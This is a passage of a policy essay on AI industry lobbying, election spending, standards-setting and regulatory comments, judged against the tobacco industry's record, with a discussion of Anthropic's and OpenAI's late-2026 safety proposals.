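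Anthropic has long called for safety legislation, so a leaked draft bill weaker than its public position looks damning. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports how angry some safety advocates were. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. On 7 December Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone further than intended, and that he had not read the text (summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

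Hashim thinks that Anthropic wrote defensively because the Trump administration had targeted it, and that it wanted courts to protect it from a hostile government. That explanation is possible, but the same provisions would suit a company that wanted weak rules for commercial reasons. Unlike a tobacco memo, the leaked draft doesn't reveal the company's motive. Only the emails in which staff discussed the draft could show which consideration decided its wording.

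The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, may eventually obtain internal company documents like these. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such records could show what a company knew about a danger while it was reassuring customers, a comparison that badly damaged the tobacco industry.

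The records the Commission collects are less likely to explain lobbying, since the investigation concerns how companies treat consumers. The Commission also normally keeps those records confidential unless it brings a case. Researchers got the tobacco papers because the settlements required the companies to publish them. A settlement with an AI developer that included only a fine would give outsiders little more information than they have now.

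### Three explanations for asking to be regulated

Without such papers, observers have to judge developers by what they propose. The most charitable explanation for a company asking to be regulated is that its leaders believe their technology is dangerous and want everyone to handle it carefully. The company need not be sacrificing its own interests. If customers and investors reward speed, each company may skip precautions that all of them would prefer to take, and only a common rule lets them stop.

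*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a version of this mathematically. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model with some mix of safety and performance, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. When weak rules bind only the specialist, the final product can end up less safe than with no rules at all. Suitable rules on both companies raise both safety and performance, because each company can count on the other to do its part. In such a situation, even a selfish developer could have good reason to ask for a law that binds it.

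Stigler offers a more suspicious explanation. Government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping out newcomers or weakening substitutes. Each established company gains a lot, while the cost to each consumer is too small to notice, so the companies lobby harder and usually win. Stigler's examples included occupational licences and state limits on truck weights, which helped the railroads. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the theory to technology companies, arguing that those calling for regulation often help write rules that turn public fears into protection from competition.

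David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, makes this charge against Anthropic. Axios reported that he called its November proposals "regulatory capture". Some on the left have similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Other critics suspect developers of using talk of catastrophe to distract from present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse by talking up the possible end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only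 the companies can control what they have built. He notes that no executive who signed a 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models then observed one.

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. European politicians began talking about extinction in 2023, and the President of the European Commission later pushed to weaken the AI Act. But the finished Act includes duties for models that pose systemic risk, which are hard to explain if talk of catastrophe only served to distract lawmakers. Some large companies also play down such talk. Transformer quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, telling people to worry about current problems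 instead of "speculative future risks". A company can benefit from emphasizing either current or future risks, depending on which rules it wants to avoid.

### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law based on five principles. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. It would also impose "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI, and let government control the pace of the most advanced work. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

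Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). These steps cost the company something, which is some evidence that it is sincere. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

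Sacks's answer to all such plans, which he gave in September, is that the companies should slow down if they are worried and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm, than on government approval. His challenge is partly fair, since Anthropic's own measures show that a company can slow down somewhat alone. But a developer that slows down a lot may still lose its position to a less careful one.

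The plan is aimed at frontier companies, so it would do little to protect Anthropic from small start-ups, the usual victims in Stigler's theory. Karpf's worry that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is winning is more plausible. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's first version in September, which seems odd if the plan would mainly hurt their companies. But all the leading developers might gain from a slower and cheaper race, and Stigler's theory also covers industries that use government to restrain competition among themselves.

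The charge of distraction fits Amodei's essay poorly, because the essay asks for legal duties on work that companies are doing now. It fits the leaked draft better, which would have allowed self-certified evaluators and barred federal standards. Yet the draft would have left state laws on child safety in place, an odd choice for a company trying to draw attention away from present harms. A company that expects a law also has a simpler, political reason to propose its own version early, whatever it thinks about the danger. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that their leaders want AI legislation.

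OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November, the same day Amodei's came out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would agree on a limit and need adequate safeguards before moving past it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

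A cap on capability would bind the most advanced companies first, including OpenAI, so it would give them little protection against smaller rivals and could help those rivals catch up. The proposal better supports the suspicion that developers are steering government towards voluntary standards, because the limits concern systems well beyond human ability and the companies would negotiate them among themselves. The offer may still be sincere, but a company could support it for years without giving anything up.

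Much depends on how the limit would be measured. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

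On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He added that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and can add abilities without improving its text prediction. These are sound reasons for a safety-minded company to reject the measure, but a company that expected to hit the limit before its rivals would also have reason to raise them. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, which is more than a company intent on blocking the idea would need to do. Engineers can check whether he is right about perplexity without knowing his motives.

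### Observations that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different behaviour in some situations:

| Situation | Sincere concern | Protection from rivals | Steering attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule would cost the company more than its rivals | Supports it if it improves safety | Opposes it | Supports it only if it is voluntary or far off |
| Private lobbying | Matches the public position | Strict where rivals would struggle | Weaker than the public position |
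| The company falls behind | Keeps asking for rules | Drops rules that favour the leader | Little change |
| Rules on present harms | Accepts sensible ones | Depends on who pays | Resists them |

Amodei's speed limit could provide the clearest test, the one in the first row. Suppose the law made every developer wait 75 days whenever its own new model passed a fixed level of ability. The leader would wait first and its followers later, so their order would stay roughly the same. If only a model stronger than any already in use triggered the wait, the leader would lose 75 days each time and its followers would lose nothing. If Anthropic supported the second version while it was ahead, it would be hard to explain that support as an attempt to protect itself from rivals.

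Anthropic's opposition would be less informative. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more power to pull other companies towards safer practices when it leads the field. Someone who believes that could sincerely oppose a rule that would end Anthropic's lead, and an outside observer could not distinguish their actions from those of someone who only wanted to stay ahead. The observer might be able to learn the motive from a memo in which Anthropic's staff compared the two versions of the rule.

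## Public records of money, access and committee seats

The public can see what Anthropic spends on federal lobbying in the US, though not its internal emails. US law requires companies to report this spending every quarter, and election law requires disclosure of much of the money behind candidates. The European Union also keeps a lobbying register, but companies estimate their own figures for it. Anyone can use these filings to compare AI developers with each other and with tobacco or drug companies.

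### Lobbying in Washington

The specialist AI developers still spend much less than the large technology companies. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for six companies:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
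| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from AI models, and together they spent about half as much on lobbying as Meta. Meta, Google and Microsoft also build models, but they lobby on advertising, competition law and children's safety online as well. Their filings list the subjects they raised but not the amount spent on each, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent lobbying on AI.

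AI developers' lobbying budgets are growing fast from almost nothing. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the subjects it lobbied on included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

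The same three companies spent about $7.5 million combined in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for those companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to show a trend.

Makers of drugs and other health products spent more than $380 million on lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles the same federal filings. The tobacco industry has spent roughly $20 million to $30 million a year over the past decade. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their pace from the first half of 2026 for the full year, together they would spend about half as much as the tobacco industry. Meta alone spends about as much as the whole tobacco industry. *Big AI Spends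 Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company.

The tobacco industry's record for lobbying spending was much higher, at around $70 million in 1998, when Congress was considering a national tobacco bill that ultimately failed. Companies spend most when a law threatens them, so a rising budget is better evidence that they expect legislation than that they are winning.

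### Lobbying in Brussels

Digital companies raised their spending on EU lobbying from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the totals from entries in the EU register.

That is an increase of a third in two years. Spending by big corporate lobbies as a whole took five years to grow as much, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), which covers the 162 companies and trade associations that declare more than €1 million a year. For 2026, campaigners counted at least €381.7 million in corporate lobbying spending, up 7.8% in a year, according to *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

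Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million of the €151 million digital lobbying total in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals. Not all five are AI developers in the sense used here, and the total also includes chip makers such as Qualcomm. The register records one yearly sum for each organisation, so spending on the AI Act can't be separated from spending on app stores.

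In this register, technology companies declare more spending than pharmaceutical companies, the reverse of the pattern in Washington. The ten biggest technology companies outspend the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Meta declares more than €10 million a year. Philip Morris International declared a little over €5 million for 2013, when the EU was negotiating its last major tobacco law, which suggests that a company can campaign hard in Brussels on a modest budget.

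### Former officials and advisory seats

Technology companies also spend money on lobbyists, including former officials. About three-quarters of Google's and Meta's accredited EU lobbyists used to work for the EU or a member state, according to SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*. In Washington, Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, about one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

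Economists have measured what such contacts are worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked US lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. The study measured fees, not laws, so it doesn't show what clients got from the connection.

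President Trump appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council on AI, where they can give advice without going through a lobbyist. Issue One's claim that the seats gave them "direct influence over federal policy" needs separate evidence that their advice changed policy.

### Election spending in 2026

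Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Two networks fought over Congress, while Meta concentrated on the states:

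| Group | Main backers | Aim | Known contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Light regulation and a single national standard | $25 million from each founder and $25 million from the Brockmans |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic |
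| Meta's state committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to the technology industry | $65 million in two committees |

The split makes it hard to treat "the AI industry" as a single lobby, as most tobacco research could treat cigarette companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals, and likens this spending to that of oil and pharmaceutical companies. The total fairly measures how much a small group can spend, but it combines money for and against stricter AI rules.

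The filings also have gaps. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the newsletter Citation Needed's election tracker shows $75.1 million. Some of the difference may be money raised by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

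The biggest contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

The side that wanted stricter AI rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The defeat may look like a warning to anyone thinking of writing an AI safety bill, and Leading the Future may have meant it as one. However, an observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took the group's lack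 of celebration as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat.

Leading the Future did poorly in competitive races in November. Its Republican arm and a committee that supports data centres spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Aaron Flint, the network's candidate for a House seat in Montana, also lost.

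Public First did no better in Florida's 25th district, where it spent $857,000 on a Republican challenger. Leading the Future spent $260,000 on the Democratic incumbent, who won.

The money may have had some effect despite these losses. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates were struggling regardless of who paid for their advertising, and some might have lost by more without the money. Voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Still, Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

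Success rates are even less informative than losses, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) divided the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks the small sums spent on safe seats reward loyalty to the industry, so they may still buy goodwill.

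Meta's spending had better results. The company put $65 million into two committees, one of them only for California, to counter what it called a flood of burdensome state AI bills (AllSides, 2026, *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*). At least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*).

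KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that most of the California wins came in safe Democratic districts. Comparing them with Fairshake's safe seats is misleading, because California lets two Democrats face each other in November. In a district that always elects a Democrat, the real contest is between those two. Money could matter a good deal in such a race, since voters can't go by party and few know the candidates. The test will be how the nine vote on AI bills from 2027.

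Anthropic's spending has also drawn criticism. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the company gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It gave a second $20 million in July. Some lawmakers suspect the company of seeking protection from rivals, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The donations are equally consistent with that motive and with sincere concern.

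### Philanthropies on the side of stricter rules

Foundations have paid for much of the policy research on catastrophic risks from AI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

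Open Philanthropy also pays for staff inside government. *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (2023), Bordelon's investigation for Politico, describes the fellowships of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows and paid their salaries while they worked on AI policy.

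Critics told Politico that the network was distracting Congress from present harms and that the licensing rules it encouraged would protect the leading AI companies. Developers face much the same charges. The critics had some grounds, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

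Companies have paid for congressional staff too. Politico reported later in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so it accepts outside help. Even if the fellows are fully independent, an office that relies on them will hear more about the problems their funders care about.

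Bloomberg Philanthropies has given more than $1 billion to tobacco control around the world, some of it for staff and legal help in governments. In 2021 members of the Philippine Congress attacked the country's drug regulator for accepting money from Bloomberg-funded groups while it was writing rules on e-cigarettes. Health researchers usually answer this criticism by saying that a charity earns nothing from a smoking ban, whereas a cigarette company loses sales. That answer works less well for AI, because some funders of safety research have also owned shares in an AI developer.

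### How tobacco companies kept a misleading test

Anyone who wants to weaken a rule can also try to influence the technical standard behind it, and few voters or journalists will notice. The best-known case is the standard for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. A machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and a filter collects the residue for weighing.

Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes, which let in air and dilute the smoke. The testing machine leaves the holes open, but smokers cover many of them with their lips and fingers. They also take deeper and more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they are used to. A cigarette can therefore score low on the machine but deliver much more to a smoker.

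*Whose Standard Is It, Anyway?* (Bialous and Yach, 2001) uses the tobacco industry's internal documents to trace how this method became an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) assigns tobacco to a technical committee, TC 126. Much of the committee's science came from CORESTA, a research association of tobacco companies, which ran the studies and proposed methods that ISO later turned into standards. Health groups were largely absent. The paper concludes that these standards are not an adequate guide for regulation and that nobody should base health claims on them.

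A 2001 EU directive then made the ISO method part of the law, limiting cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar and 1 milligram of nicotine as measured by that method. When the Dutch public health institute RIVM tested 100 brands in 2018 with the filter holes covered and larger, more frequent puffs, nearly all exceeded the limits.

However, the US government accepted the flawed test willingly. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company described the 35-millilitre puff in 1936, and the US Federal Trade Commission adopted essentially the same test in 1967, before light cigarettes took over the market. The companies' control of the later science helps to explain why a test with known faults lasted for decades. Internal company documents and measurements of how far the standard understates what smokers inhale make the case persuasive in a way that a membership list alone could not.

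### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Most of the public records available so far for AI in Europe are membership lists. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write the technical standards for the AI Act, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send delegates, whose employers generally pay for their time and travel over several years. Large companies can afford this more easily than charities or universities.

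*Bias Baked In* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The study argues that a committee like this should not interpret fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, behind closed doors.

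The 55% combines consultancies with the companies that the standards will bind, although a consultant who earns fees from helping companies comply might prefer a demanding standard. Companies also differ in what they want. A hospital supplier that buys AI systems, for example, may want strict duties on whoever makes them.

The committee's procedures offer some protection too. Members work by consensus where they can, and national bodies, not individual delegates, cast the formal votes. The EU pays for consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part, though they cannot vote. A finished standard carries no presumption of compliance until the Commission accepts it.

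None of these protections makes up for a lack of people. In most committees, the members who write the first draft and answer hundreds of technical comments decide most of the content. A trade union with one delegate cannot do this work in several working groups at once.

JTC 21 also has less to do with the most advanced models than its critics sometimes imply. The Commission's request covers standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on the Code of Practice for now.

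SOMO believes industry won an earlier and larger victory. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, and SOMO counts 37 of the group's 56 experts as technology industry representatives. It argues that this majority led to the decision to regulate AI as a product and have private standards bodies fill in the details.

That explanation is possible, but the EU has regulated machinery, toys and other goods in the same way since the 1980s, and officials might well have chosen the method again without prompting from Google. To show that the expert group changed the Commission's choice, SOMO would need evidence that the Commission had been considering another approach and dropped it on the group's advice.

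### What political scientists find about money and policy

Researchers have had trouble confirming the common assumption that political money buys votes. For *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. They also asked why companies give so little if a few thousand dollars can buy policies worth billions, and concluded that donations usually can't buy such policies.

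In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) studied very close elections, in which luck largely decides whether a company's preferred candidate wins. If winning candidates repaid their donors, a company's share price should rise when its candidate narrowly wins. The researchers found no such benefit on average. The study covers ordinary corporate donations, which the law limits, so its result may not carry over to super PACs that can spend $8 million on one race.

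The evidence that money buys access is much stronger. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between local campaigners and the member of Congress. All the campaigners had donated to campaigns, but the group revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. Because the selection was random, the donations must explain the difference.

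Meeting with officials does not necessarily lead to a change in the law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, chosen at random so that famous fights would not dominate. The better-funded side was only slightly more likely to win. On most issues, policy did not change over four years, regardless of how much anyone spent.

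This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because existing policy already reflects earlier contests that rich groups may have won, and an industry that wants no new rules gets what it wants whenever none pass. AI developers that oppose federal safety law have been in that position for most of the period since ChatGPT came out.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compares 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of different groups. Wealthy Americans and business groups had substantial influence on whether a policy was adopted, and average citizens had almost none once the other groups' preferences were taken into account. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, which leaves few cases for separating their influence. The study also did not measure how much the groups spent to influence policy.

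Karam Kang's (2016) study of energy companies, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, partly reconciles these results. A small change in a policy's chance of passing is valuable when a lot of money depends on the outcome. Kang estimates that lobbying had a very small effect on that chance, but that companies earned an average return of more than 130% on what they spent.

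Suppose that an AI safety law would cost a developer $500 million, and that $5 million of lobbying lowers its chance of passing from 50% to 48%. The lobbying reduces the developer's expected cost from the law by $10 million, twice what it spent. But someone studying that one law would see only whether it passed, so they could not detect the two-point change. Kang needed hundreds of policies to estimate the effect of lobbying, and only a handful of laws cover advanced AI.

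Money may also influence a bill before it reaches a vote. Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, found that donations were linked to how hard members of Congress worked on a bill in committee, for example by offering amendments and speaking in negotiations. Studies of final votes miss this kind of help, as well as bills that are never introduced.

Lobbying and election filings show attempts at influence and unequal resources, but not results, so inferring influence from them can overestimate or underestimate it. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina, and the only apparent effect was that its candidate got a nickname. If a legislator saw the campaign against Bores and quietly dropped an AI bill in response, no filing would record it.

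At least one legislator, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, was not deterred. The White House pressed him in 2026 to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won, according to Axios, and he plans to continue working on AI policy. Researchers could look for legislators who were deterred by comparing the AI bills introduced before and after the New York primary, and by asking the sponsors of abandoned bills why they stopped.

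## Comparing what companies asked for with what rules say

Spending records show how much a company spent on lobbying but seldom what it wanted. Companies state their requests in written submissions to government consultations, and most governments publish these submissions. Researchers compare the requests with the draft and final versions of a rule, or examine the evidence the company cites to support them.

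Comparing companies' requests with the final rules can establish more when officials explain their decisions, as they did with South Africa's tax on sugary drinks. The government proposed a 20% rate but adopted about 11%. *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* (Abdool Karim, Kruger and Hofman, 2020) examined 23 submissions from companies, trade associations and industry-funded researchers. Sixteen opposed the tax outright, and six opposed only the parts that affected their own products. Fruit juice producers, for instance, accepted a tax on fizzy drinks but not on pure juice. One business association predicted 18,000 to 24,000 job losses, more than three times the Treasury's estimate. The Treasury's responses indicate that it cut the rate mainly because of industry's warnings about jobs.

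Those responses are good evidence on Carpenter and Moss's second question, whether the rule changed because of the industry. They don't settle whether the change hurt the public. More than a quarter of South Africa's workforce was unemployed, and a government might reasonably give up some health benefit to save jobs if the forecasts were sound.

### What 2,664 comments on AI cited

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies. They removed form letters, duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Businesses were the largest group of commenters.

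A language model then extracted the citations. When the researchers checked its extractions against documents they had labelled by hand, about four in five were correct, and the model had found 80% to 90% of the citations. The final set contained 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites and about a fifth to research articles. The rest were to government documents and laws.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how many each type of commenter would include at the same length. They put a typical business comment at 4.01 citations. Civil society groups cited 2.32 times as many sources, so a civil society comment of that length would have 4.01 × 2.32, or about 9.3. The same multiplication gives the other figures here:

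| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups are too small to be statistically reliable, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did.

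This result counts against what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", in which companies with large budgets send an agency so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, business comments would probably cite many technical sources. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and about six websites for every research article. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses did.

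Comparing comments of equal length could miss some swamping, because a company can overwhelm an agency by writing more. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. But the totals suggest that businesses did not make up the difference by writing longer comments. They cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities. Even with the trade associations' 443 works added, industry cited fewer than civil society.

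A more serious problem is that companies can submit technical information, such as descriptions of their own safety tests, without citing anything. Regulators depend on companies most for this kind of information, and companies can also share it in private meetings. Given the study's findings, businesses probably don't overwhelm agencies with published evidence in their comments, but information capture could still happen in other ways.

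Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. Citation counts can't support that distinction, because a campaign group can cite nine sources that all favour the same policy. The researchers did not analyse how commenters used their sources.

### Trade associations and companies' own research

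Compared with individual businesses, trade associations cited laws more than three times as often and government documents more than twice as often, but they did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write from their own experience and associations make the legal case. This would suit companies, because an agency has to defend its rules in court and can't easily ignore a legal objection. It would also mean that anyone who reads only a company's own comment misses part of its argument.

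The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference between the groups. Self-citation was common in every group, though just 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Businesses did stand out for how often they cited preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, when citing their own research. Preprints made up 64% of these citations, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. An official who follows such a citation from a business finds a company's claim about its own technology that no independent reviewer has checked.

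However, the business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. AI researchers of all kinds routinely publish preprints, which made up 42% of all research citations in the study, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. The researchers also write in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". That contradicts their figures, in which businesses' own research made up 15.6% of the research works they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities.

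This is hard to apply to AI developers mainly because "business" includes every kind of company, so OpenAI and Google are counted with companies that buy AI systems or compete with them. Some businesses that respond to these consultations oppose the developers. One form letter, which the researchers removed as a duplicate, came from the owner of a small entertainment business who complained that OpenAI and Google were threatening businesses like it. The average for all businesses could be low even if a few developers cite a great deal.

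The study also measures what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it. Many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, so for those the researchers had no rule to compare with the comments.

### What the tobacco and food studies did differently

Two health studies gave Tran and colleagues reason to expect industry to use evidence differently from other groups. By Tran and colleagues' account, Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) found that opponents of the US Food and Drug Administration's tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources without peer review and on sources with conflicts of interest. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) found that the food industry, in its submissions to international consultations on preventing chronic disease, referred to its own evidence more often than other commenters did.

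These findings don't directly contradict the AI study. Hemmerich and colleagues grouped commenters by whether they supported the rules, whereas Tran and colleagues grouped them by type of organisation. The AI study therefore put companies that wanted an AI rule in the same group as companies that wanted to stop it. If opponents of AI rules also choose weaker sources, the study would not have detected it.

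The evidence on AI is also at an earlier stage. Tobacco and food companies were disputing harms that a large independent literature had already established, so their reliance on weak or conflicted sources was informative. For the newest AI models, the developer's own report may contain the only detailed test results published. Citing that report may be self-serving, but the report can also be the most useful evidence a company can offer.

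### Whether officials act on comments

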